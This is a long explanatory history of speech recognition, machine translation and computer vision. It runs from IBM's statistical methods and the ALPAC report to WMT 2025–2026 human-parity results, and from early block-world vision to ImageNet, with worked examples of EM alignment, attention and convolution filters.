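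By 1984 the group's system, Tangora, could transcribe sentences from IBM's office correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Speakers had to pause between words, and the system needed separate training for each speaker. Jelinek says that it ran in essentially real time, whereas Communications of the ACM says that a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. Jelinek gives no error rate, so his account shows how large the task was more clearly than how well Tangora did it. By the end of the 1990s, products built on the same approach could transcribe continuous speech on home computers.

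### Why the methods spread

Other researchers also tried this. ARPA began a six-year speech programme in 1971, and most of its participants used stored templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek thought the programme's best system was Dragon, which two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon had based on hidden Markov models. He was not a neutral judge, since IBM later hired both of them.

Comparing systems also required a measure of how hard each task was. IBM introduced perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the recogniser has to choose from at each point. IBM's first test used artificial sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". By Jelinek's figures, it had a perplexity of 7, while the task on which the ARPA programme had met its goals was easier, with a perplexity of 2.

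Later government programmes tested rival systems on the same material. In the early 1990s ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, supervised tests of translation programs on texts that neither of the leading systems had trained on, and the Message Understanding Conferences scored programs on extracting facts from reports. Researchers who disagreed about how language works could still agree on which system had performed best. In *Statistical Methods*, Ney (2009) lists comparative evaluations among the main lessons of 30 years of speech research, along with data-driven methods and the small contribution of linguistics.

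Teaching and shared data also helped. IBM's group taught courses on its methods in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986. In 1987 Jelinek persuaded DARPA to support a shared collection of text, which became the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. A small university group could then train a model without spending years gathering material. The formula was also easy to reuse, and IBM changed little except the symbols when it turned to translation in 1987.

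Much of this work, including IBM's, wasn't called AI, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Rule-based programs also remained in use under other names, such as "business logic".

### The case for linguistic knowledge

Many linguists thought the statistical approach was a mistake. In 1969, Noam Chomsky called the "probability of a sentence" "an entirely useless" notion. According to *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012), which quotes him, most experts in language processing and AI agreed. When IBM submitted its first translation results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer replied that "the crude force of computers is not science".

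Linguists and statisticians were less divided than Jelinek suggested when he joked that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. His group was sure that a grammatical model would beat trigrams, and in 1987 it paid for a large collection of hand-parsed sentences to train one. It also tried adding parts of speech to the language model, but this didn't help.

Yorick Wilks's *Developments in MT Research in the US* (1993) made a more careful case against relying on statistics alone. Wilks accepted that IBM had done better than sceptics expected, and he refused to change the tests just because his own side disliked the results. But he thought purely statistical methods could improve only up to a point. IBM's translation program had levelled off at a success rate of about 40% of sentences, he wrote, and improved only after the group added word tables and other linguistic knowledge. It still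 did worse in the DARPA tests than SYSTRAN, an older rule-based system. In the fact-extraction contests, the best programs were hybrids.

Wilks's favourite hard case was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." A translator into a language with grammatical gender has to decide who fell, which requires knowing what bullets do. Trigrams don't help because the relevant words are too far apart. Wilks was right about trigrams, but he also assumed that much longer contexts would never be practical. He remarked that generating whole novels would be trivial if programs could use chains of 75,000 words. Today's language models can take in more text than that, although they use neural networks instead of tables of counts. Richard Sutton later used speech recognition as one example in a general argument about the power of computation.

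### Reasons a person can read

Wilks also complained that nobody could find out why IBM's program had chosen a translation, or correct an error except by giving it more data. A doctor who doubted MYCIN's advice could get a justification from it, and Cyc still lists every step of an argument and the source of every fact. The only explanation for a trigram model choosing "parts" over "parks" is that one product of probabilities was larger. Pearl's networks keep more of the meaning because each arrow represents a relationship between named things, but the most successful language systems did not use such networks.

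Readable rules could also obscure the reasoning behind them. MYCIN's rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that resists most common antibiotics and often kills patients. The rule's certainty factor combined the likelihood of the infection and the danger of missing it into one number, so a doctor reading the rule couldn't separate the two.

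## How did machine translation change, and how does it now compare with human translators?

Machine translation began with hand-written rules. Around 1990, researchers turned to statistics from translated text, and in the mid-2010s they turned to neural networks. In the 2025 round of the field's main yearly test, the best program beat a professional's translation in eight of the 14 language pairs with usable results, lost in five and tied in one. The 2026 results look close to level. Programs are still weaker on speech and some smaller languages, and they make serious errors that automatic checks can miss.

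### Six rules and a committee

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times reported it on the front page. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the demonstration was probably the most influential publicity the field has ever had.

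The program, which IBM built with Georgetown University, had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings and six grammar rules. One rule reversed two words, so that "gyeneral mayor" came out as "major general". Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, and the linguist Paul Garvin chose the sentences, most of them short statements about organic chemistry, so the rules only had to work on text that their designers had picked. The newspapers reported how small the experiment was, but they also printed Dostert's forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machine translation might be "an accomplished fact" in important fields.

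Ten years later the agencies paying for this research asked for an independent assessment. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, reported in 1966. It examined the demand for translation and the quality and cost of machine output, and found no shortage of human translators. In one experiment, raters found human translations of Russian scientific text clearly easier to understand and more faithful than machine translations. Readers of unedited machine output were about a fifth slower and understood less. Correcting the output wasn't reliably easier than translating from scratch. Of 22 translators who tried it, eight found it easier, eight found it harder and six saw no difference.

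ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending on better tools for human translators, such as automatic dictionaries, and on basic research in computational linguistics. It didn't want funders to judge that research by early practical results. The committee was right about the programs it tested. Funders mostly acted on its negative conclusion, and basic research got much less support than the committee had recommended.

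### How IBM's program learned from parliament

Warren Weaver had suggested a statistical approach to translation in 1949. In 1990, Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM argued in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* that the real obstacles had been slow computers and a lack of machine-readable text. By then computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950, and the Canadian parliament published its proceedings in English and French. The group obtained about 100 million words of the English text, with the matching French, and extracted three million sentence pairs.

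The program used the noisy-channel formula from speech recognition, searching for the English sentence that maximised P(French | English) × P(English). The language model, which supplies P(English), mainly helps to put the words in order. To demonstrate this, the group shuffled the words of 38 short English sentences and had a trigram model reassemble them. It restored 24 exactly and put another eight in an order that kept the meaning.

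The first term, the translation model, was new. It treats each French word as the product of one English word, and a full set of such links is an alignment. For "John does beat the dog" and "Le chien est battu par Jean", the alignment is:

| English word | French words it produces | Fertility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John | Jean | 1 |
| does | (none) | 0 |
| beat | est battu | 2 |
| the | le | 1 |
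| dog | chien | 1 |
| (no English word) | par | 1 |

Fertility is the number of French words that an English word produces. The probability of the alignment is the product of the probabilities of the fertilities, the word translations, and each word's position in the sentence.

The parliament's translators hadn't marked which words matched. If the group had known these alignments, it could have estimated the probabilities by counting, but it needed the probabilities to work out the likely alignments. Expectation-maximisation solves this problem by starting with a guess and alternating between the two calculations.

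In a simplified example that leaves out fertility and word order, the whole training text is two pairs, "the dog" / "le chien" and "the cat" / "le chat". At the start, every English word is equally likely to produce any of the three French words.

1. **Round 1.** Each French word divides one count between the two English words in its pair, in proportion to the current probabilities. These are all equal, so every share is a half. "The" collects half a count of "le" from each pair, half a count of "chien" and half a count of "chat". Dividing by its total of 2 gives new probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. "Dog" collects half of "le" and half of "chien", so each gets 0.50.
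2. **Round 2.** "Chien" now has a probability of 0.25 from "the" and 0.50 from "dog", so "dog" gets two thirds of its count. "Le" still divides evenly. The new totals make "the" more likely to produce "le", and "dog" more likely to produce "chien".

| Probability | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the" produces "le" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "the" produces "chien" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
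| "dog" produces "le" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| "dog" produces "chien" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Further rounds raise the probability of matching "the" with "le" and "dog" with "chien" until both matches are nearly certain. The program, which has no dictionary, infers them only from the fact that "le" appears in both pairs, as "the" does, while "chien" appears only with "dog".

### From "bravo" to Candide

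In the group's first experiment, the program estimated about 81 million parameters, one for each pairing of 9,000 English words with 9,000 French ones, from 40,000 pairs of sentences. This was feasible because most of those pairings never occur in the same pair of sentences, so their probabilities fall to zero. The results were mostly sensible. "Not" usually produced two French words, most likely "pas" and "ne". But "hear" produced "bravo" with a probability of 0.992, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" when French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!" This translation was right for the training text but would be wrong almost anywhere else.

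In the second experiment, the system translated 73 new sentences from French, using an English vocabulary of 1,000 words. Brown and colleagues counted 48% of the results as reasonable. Four matched the official translation exactly, and 18 expressed the same meaning in other words. The count is generous because it also includes 13 possible translations of the French that differed in meaning from the official version. Of the remaining results, 11 were wrong and 27 were ungrammatical.

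Correcting the output took 776 keystrokes, against 1,916 to type the official translations from scratch, which the group counted as a saving of about 60%. But one of its members made the corrections, and the keystroke count excludes the time spent reading the French and finding the mistakes. ALPAC's translators, who had to do both, were evenly split on whether editing was easier.

IBM's later system, Candide, trained on 2,205,733 sentence pairs. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reported that training took about 3,600 hours of processor time, spread over fifteen workstations. Expectation-maximisation can settle on a poor solution, so the group trained five models of increasing complexity, each starting from the previous one's results. The simplest model, which resembles the "dog" and "cat" example, always reaches its best possible solution.

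Candide also used a good deal of linguistics. Before applying its statistical model, it translated names and numbers by rule, reduced verbs to their infinitives, and rearranged English phrases such as "my aunt's pen" to resemble the French "le stylo de ma tante".

Candide competed with the rule-based Systran in the ARPA tests. These tests scored translations from 0 to 1 for fluency (whether the English is well formed) and adequacy (how much of the meaning is preserved).

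| | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Person using Candide's draft | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.850 |

Candide's English was better than Systran's but lost more of the meaning, so Wilks's judgement that Candide did worse in these tests holds only for adequacy. Unaided human translators scored 0.83 to 0.84, far above both programs. In 1993, people who worked from Candide's draft with an electronic dictionary did about as well as unaided translators in 62.5% of the time. This result is better evidence than the keystroke count that machines help translators, and the method is close to the partnership between people and machines that Bar-Hillel recommended in 1959. The group's stated aim was still fully automatic, high-quality translation, which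 it admitted was far off.

### Phrases, vectors and attention

Brown and colleagues listed two weaknesses that later methods fixed. Their model couldn't generate a French word from several English words together, so for "to go" it generated "aller" from "go" and nothing from "to". It also treated "va", "vais" and "vont", three forms of the same French verb, as unrelated words, so examples of one didn't improve its estimates for the others.

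Phrase-based systems, which dominated from about 2003, fixed the first problem. They ran IBM's alignment method on the training text, then stored every short run of words that matched a run in the other language, along with how often the two matched. "To go" could become "aller" as a unit. To translate a sentence, the program cut it into known phrases, translated each one, and tried different orders, using a language model to help choose among them. Google's online translator worked this way until it began switching to neural networks in 2016. The phrases were usually only a few words long, so the output as a whole often read badly even when the individual pieces read well.

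Word vectors fixed the second problem. When a network trains on text, words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns about "va" carries over to "vont".

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google showed that a neural network could do the whole translation. One part, the encoder, took in the source sentence a word at a time and compressed it into 8,000 numbers. Another, the decoder, used those numbers to produce the translation a word at a time. A long sentence had to fit into the same 8,000 numbers as a short one. In the same year Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this limit with attention, which lets the decoder use every source word again at each step.

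Suppose a program is translating "the green apple" as "la pomme verte" and has written "la". The decoder produces a query vector, and each English word has a key vector. In this invented example, the first number in each vector stands for nouns and the second for adjectives. The query is (2, 0) because a noun should come next. To score a word, the program multiplies the first numbers of the query and the word's key, multiplies the second numbers, and adds the two products. It then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results to get the weights.

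| English word | Key | Score | e^score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 4.5% |
| green | (0, 1.5) | 0 | 1.0 | 4.5% |
| apple | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 20.1 | 91% |

The decoder then receives an average of the information about all three words, with "apple" making up 91% of it, and writes "pomme". If the next query is (0, 2), "green" gets 91% and the decoder writes "verte". The weights do much the same job as IBM's alignments, but the program computes them separately for each sentence and can spread them over several words. In a real network, training sets the numbers that produce the queries and keys.

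The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses attention throughout. Each source word attends to the others, as in the earlier "bank" example. Each new French word attends to the French already written, which is how "verte" can get its feminine ending from "pomme". Words far apart in a sentence can affect each other directly, which was not possible in trigram models. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a text at once instead of one after another. This suits modern chips and made it practical to train much larger models.

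Large language models learn from text in many languages, most of it not translated from another language. They can translate on request, process a whole document at once, and follow instructions about tone or terminology. By 2024 most entrants in the field's yearly competition used them, but the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) was "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". Some entries now use extra compute on each passage. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a translation, refines it repeatedly, and then compares the versions in pairs to choose the best.

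### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its program had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters scored single sentences without seeing the rest of the article, and their scores for the program and for professional translators did not differ significantly.

Two teams re-examined the output that year. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators which version was more accurate. The translators preferred the machine's version 50% of the time and the human's 41% when they saw single sentences, but preferred the human's 52% of the time and the machine's 37% when they saw whole documents. A program that translates each sentence separately may call the same office by two different names, which a reader can't notice from one sentence. Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half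 of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Such text tends to be simpler, and the human translators did better than the machine on sentences first written in Chinese.

Microsoft's result was valid, but only under easy conditions. Later tests met most of the critics' demands, so the recent results are much stronger evidence.

### Results from 2025

The competition, WMT, is part of the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to be difficult. The texts included news, social media posts, fiction, transcribed speech and a few other kinds, all originally in the source language. Where there was enough material, the organisers kept the documents that a program predicted would be hardest to translate. Raters, many of them professional translators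 or linguists, saw each passage in the context of its document, marked every error as minor or major, and gave a score from 0 to 100.

The table compares the human reference translation with the best program's translation. The best program was Algharb for Chinese, GPT-4.1 for Arabic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the other languages. Scores can't be compared across rows because the raters and texts differ.

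| Languages | Human reference | Best program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
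| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, though the Maasai scores are too low to be meaningful. Two more language pairs were scored on a different scale. The human translation ranked first from Japanese to Chinese and tied with two programs from English to Korean. English to Italian had no human translation for comparison, and the best program scored 79.4.

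The human references are a weak point in this comparison. Professionals wrote them, but without the rounds of editing given to a published book or a sworn legal translation. The Russian reference scored below nine programs, which may be due as much to the quality of that translation as to the quality of the programs. Raters also disagreed a great deal in some languages. On passages that all of them scored, the correlation between raters was 0.96 for Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese. A single person rated all the translations from Czech into German.

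Closer checks have mostly favored the machine translations. A researcher with translation experience re-rated 40 of the Serbian documents and still put Gemini clearly ahead of the human translation, although the human translation had slightly more strikingly idiomatic passages. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-rated a sample of the 2024 competition's output with a finer method and found that programs beat the human reference on accuracy, but that the ranking depended on how the translations were scored.

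The 2025 results therefore show that the best programs match or beat ordinary commissioned translations by professionals in many language pairs, but not that programs match the best human translators.

### Results from 2026

For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every system and to use a contrastive method that compares translations with each other. Entrants also had to follow instructions, such as to reproduce slang and stretched words like "yuhuuuuuu". Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, who entered the competition, analysed the ratings that 383 annotators gave for 16 language pairs (*In the Blind*, 2026).

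Human translation from scratch had the highest average score among the 44 systems. Human editing of machine output ranked second when every document counted equally, but eighth, below six of the programs, when every passage counted equally. These rankings are only a rough guide, because the raters scored different systems on different texts, and human translations were available for only six of the language pairs: Czech to German, Chinese to Japanese, and English to German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese.

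It is more informative to compare human translators and the strongest programs indirectly, by measuring each against Kanojia and colleagues' own entry, a selection from the output of seven models. That entry scored 5.7 points below human translation from scratch on the passages they shared. On the passages it shared with six of the strongest programs, it scored 5.9 points below their average. Counting by document, the gaps are 11.3 and 11.4. This suggests that the strongest programs and the human translators were about level, although the two comparisons cover different languages and texts.

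Automatic scoring of the same competition produced a different ranking. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that a language model placed human translation from scratch in the middle of the table, with an average rank of 13.3, while edited machine output had an average rank of 1.3. The paper suggests that the model either rewards polish or penalises translations that depart from the structure of the original. The second explanation now looks more likely, since human raters put translation from scratch first. Claims of superhuman translation that rest only on automatic scores therefore deserve some suspicion.

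### Where programs still fail

Speech was the hardest kind of text for translation programs in 2025, probably because they mostly worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes, and it was still the hardest in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots. Human translators working from scratch scored 83.4 on speech, about the same as on everything else.

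Machine translation struggles with smaller languages partly because programs produce a more widely used language instead. In 2025 they often answered in Swahili when asked for Maasai, and in Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian. Programs can still do well in languages with little presence in technology. Gemini beat the human reference in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. For Northern Sámi, one of the 2026 entries listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* still relied on dictionaries and translation rules.

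The best programs scored surprisingly high on fiction, above 94 in most of the 2025 languages, but this is weak evidence about how well they translate literature. The English test used two chapters of an amateur story, about 9,900 words, and there weren't enough stories to pick out hard ones. Kocmi and colleagues also warn that a translation can score well on error counts and still lose the author's voice. The test did not show whether a program can keep names, jokes and tone consistent over a whole novel.

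Serious errors have become less common, but they are hard to catch. Kanojia and colleagues used automatic quality scores to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, but most of the rest were fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. These had received higher quality scores than correct translations, so removing them took a separate, simple language check.

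Bar-Hillel's argument for a human editor therefore still partly holds. The quality scores in this study matched human raters' choice between two translations only 56 to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Large language models are better judges, according to *North Small Translate* (2026), which used one for its own evaluation. It is still sensible to have a person check the translation of a contract or a medical leaflet, where one wrong sentence can do real harm.

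## How did computer vision change, and how does it now compare with human sight?

Computer vision began with programs that matched line drawings to stored models of blocks. By the 2000s most researchers were feeding hand-designed measurements of an image to trained classifiers, and since 2012 neural networks have learned the measurements as well. Machines now match people at naming the objects in ordinary photographs and at comparing faces, and radiologists find more breast cancers with a program's help. But the best models of 2026 still fail at some tasks that almost any adult can do, such as counting crowded rings or telling where a cartoon fox is looking, although their scores on such tests are rising fast.

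### Blocks and line drawings

*Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (Roberts, 1963), a doctoral thesis at MIT, described a program that calculated the positions of blocks in space from a photograph. The program first reduced the photograph to a line drawing, then interpreted the drawing using three stored models: a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism. It could stretch, turn and move these models, and join them to make more complicated objects.

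Mackworth (1975), in *How to See a Simple World*, explains how the matching worked:

1. Look for a telling fragment of the drawing. The best is a corner surrounded by three complete faces, and the next best is a line with a complete face on each side.
2. Find a stored model that contains the same kind of fragment, trying the cube first, then the wedge, then the prism.
3. Pair the corners of the model with corners in the drawing. From four or more pairs, calculate how to stretch, turn and move the model so that it would look like the drawing.
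4. If the fit is good, accept the model, remove its lines from the drawing and start again on the rest. If not, try another model or a smaller fragment.

The fragments served as a heuristic, because trying every combination of blocks from every angle would have taken too long. Distance couldn't be determined from the drawing alone, since a small block nearby looks the same as a large one far away, so Roberts assumed that the object rested on the ground.

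The program also assumed that everything in view had flat faces and was built from the three models, that the camera's geometry was known, and that the line drawing had no gaps. Mackworth read Roberts's account closely and found that the program would make mistakes even when these assumptions held. Because it always tried the cube first, it would divide some objects in the wrong place. It would fail completely on a certain drawing of a wedge on top of a box, because it would find no model that fitted.

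Adolfo Guzman's 1968 program used local rules about how lines meet instead of stored models. One rule was that if three lines form a Y, the three regions around it probably belong to the same object. According to Mackworth, the program grew as people found drawings that broke its rules and Guzman added or changed rules to handle them. It still tended to treat a hole in an object as a separate object. Mackworth thought the constant patching was a sign of a basic flaw in the design.

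### The summer of 1966

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) was an MIT memo that set out a plan to build "a significant part of a visual system" over the summer. It divided the work among eleven named people, with Gerald Sussman, an undergraduate, coordinating the meetings. He is probably the source of the lone student in a popular but exaggerated story, in which MIT's AI researchers thought vision was so easy that they told one student to solve it over the summer.

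By the end of July, the system was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that didn't overlap, with evenly coloured or textured faces and a plain background. In August it would move on to busier surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. Finally, it was to name objects by matching them against a list of known ones. It would use rules that each paired a pattern with an action, so this was symbolic AI throughout.

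Leslie Lamport, later famous for his work on distributed computing, was one of the eleven. In *Summer Vision Programs*, he recalls writing Lisp code for the project and says that his own memo about it has no technical interest. In *50 years of computer vision*, Turk (2016) remembers Minsky telling a class that the group had not been so naive, and that it had put Sussman in charge to get a fresh perspective. Minsky was not a neutral witness, but the memo supports his account.

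The plan was still far too optimistic. Four years after the memo, researchers had not reliably progressed from recognizing bricks to recognizing cups. Gilbert Falk's program, which Mackworth treats as a summary of the state of the art in about 1970, worked from line drawings of nine kinds of block, each with a fixed size.

### Features designed by hand

By the 2000s most researchers had stopped writing rules for what objects look like. Instead, they designed features by hand and trained a classifier to weight them, as in Selfridge's Pandemonium, but with much better features and far more examples.

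Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs's 2005 pedestrian detector examined a window of 64 by 128 pixels. At each pixel, it compared the brightness of the neighbours on either side to find the strength and direction of any edge. It then divided the window into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and added up the strength of the edges in each of nine directions within each square. Using differences in brightness made the result less sensitive to lighting. For example, neighbours with brightnesses of 50 and 90 differ by 40, and they still differ by 40 if shade lowers them to 20 and 60.

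After adjusting each square for the contrast around it, the program had 3,780 numbers. It reported a person if the weighted sum of these numbers passed a threshold, the same rule a perceptron's response unit used. The improvement came mostly from using inputs that described the outline of a body instead of the random samples of light the Mark I had used.

Researchers designed other features for other tasks. David Lowe's SIFT, from 1999, described the area around each distinctive point in an image with 128 numbers, which hardly changed if the object turned or moved closer. To classify a whole photograph, programs often sorted these descriptions into a few thousand typical kinds and counted how many of each it contained, much as the statistical "bank" program counted words. In Paul Viola and Michael Jones's face detector of 2001, training chose a few thousand features from a pool of well over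 100,000. That was a step towards learned features, but people had still designed the pool, and every feature in it compared the brightness of rectangles.

These methods were good enough to put face detection into cheap cameras. They did less well on categories whose members vary a lot, such as chairs, and progress depended on someone devising a better measurement.

### How a network learns an edge filter

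Convolutional networks learn the measurements too, in the form of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the program slides across the image. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the brightness of the pixel underneath and adds the results. The following filter responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
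| Top | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose it passes over this patch, where higher numbers are brighter:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the top left position, the filter covers nine equal pixels. The right column adds 3 and the left column subtracts 3, so the output is 0. One step to the right, the filter covers the edge, and the output is (8 + 8 + 8) − (1 + 1 + 1) = 21. The next step also gives 21. One row down, where the edge ends, the three outputs are 0, 14 and 14.

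Engineers had used filters like this for decades with weights they chose themselves, but training can find the same weights from examples. For instance, a filter could be trained on three patches of 3 × 3 pixels, each with three identical rows, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. The filter should output 1 if the patch contains an edge and 0 otherwise. All nine weights start at zero, and after each patch every weight changes by 0.1 × (right answer − output) × the brightness of its pixel.

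| Each row of the patch | Right answer | Output | Each row of the filter afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0, 0.07, 0.17 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.72 | −0.07, 0.00, 0.10 |

After one round, the weights are negative on the left, about zero in the middle and positive on the right. Further rounds bring them to −1/3, 0 and 1/3, which are the hand-made filter's weights divided by three.

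A real network is trained with only a label for each whole image, such as "cat", rather than a correct answer for each filter. Backpropagation uses that label to adjust all the filters. The first layer usually learns filters for edges and patches of colour. The next layer applies its own filters to the first layer's outputs, so it can respond to corners and textures, and later layers respond to things like eyes or wheels. Between some layers, the network keeps only the highest output in each small area, so a slight shift of the object makes little difference.

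A convolutional network applies the same filter across the whole image, so once it has learned to detect an edge in one place, it can detect that edge anywhere. A basic perceptron had to learn a circle again for each part of its view. Sharing the filter also reduces the number of parameters. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image needs 150,528 weights, while a 3 × 3 filter over three colour channels needs 27.

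Kunihiko Fukushima had built a network with this kind of structure by 1980, and from the late 1980s researchers at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train similar networks to read digits. Training networks on large colour photographs required many more examples and much more compute.

### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet to supply example images for computer vision. The group took nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid online workers to check that the pictures showed the right thing. ImageNet was first released in 2009 and grew to more than 14 million images in about 22,000 categories.

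A yearly contest began in 2010, with 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training images. After training, programs labelled 100,000 or more new images whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. Because a photograph may show several things but had only one official label, each program could make five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matched the official label.

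| Year | System | Features | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Contest winner | Hand-designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Contest winner | Hand-designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up | Hand-designed | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Learned | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Contest winner | Learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Learned | 6.7% |
| Early 2015 | Microsoft network | Learned | 4.94% |

AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, had about 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Its 15.3% error rate came from averaging seven networks, two of which were also trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Five networks without the additional pictures got 16.4%, and a single network got 18.2%, so the lead over hand-designed features didn't depend on averaging or the additional pictures.

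### The person behind the 5.1%

The Microsoft result drew attention because it was below an estimated human error rate of 5.1%. That estimate came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, using a screen that listed all 1,000 categories with sample pictures. A second person, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12%.

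A sample of 1,500 images has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so the difference between 4.94% and 5.1% is too small to be meaningful. The task also favoured machines, because more than a hundred of the categories are breeds of dog, and many of Karpathy's mistakes came from confusing similar breeds or overlooking a category in the list. Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft said their result did not show that machines are better than people at recognising objects in general.

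Five years later, Vaishaal Shankar, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues made a better comparison. They trained five people for the task and accepted any label that correctly described something in the picture. Only the newest models of 2020 did as well as the best of the five. People were still 4 points ahead on the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, but the models made up the difference on categories such as dog breeds.

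### New photographs, false textures and altered pixels

Researchers also asked whether the networks had learned to recognise objects or just to do well on ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set using the original method, and the accuracy of existing networks fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the networks barely changed, which suggests that the field had made real progress, not just tuned its programs to the old test images. But Shankar's human labellers did equally well on both sets, and their lead over the networks in recognising objects grew to 10 points on the new one.

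ObjectNet, a harder test also from 2019, uses photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places, such as a chair lying on its side or a hammer on a bed. Networks' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points, largely because their training pictures were too narrow in range. OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, matched an older network's 76% accuracy on ImageNet without using ImageNet's training images. On the ObjectNet categories that both could be tested on, CLIP got 72% right and the older network 33%.

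Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on shape or texture by using pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22% of the time. Training on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 81%, and a very large Google model from 2023 reached 87%. The bias towards texture therefore came mainly from training, not from neural networks themselves, though these models still chose shape less often than people did.

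Adversarial images, which someone has altered very slightly to fool a network, have proved harder to deal with. In a 2014 example, a network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", with 99% confidence, after an alteration that no person could see. This can happen because networks compute weighted sums, in which many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose an image has 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Moving every number by 0.007, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by 150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01, or about 10.5.

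Training on such images helps, but it takes more compute and often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. By 2024 the best networks got about 74% right on a standard test using small pictures that had been altered. The study reporting that result estimated that people would get about 90%, because some of the alterations change what the picture seems to show.

### Elementary perception in 2026

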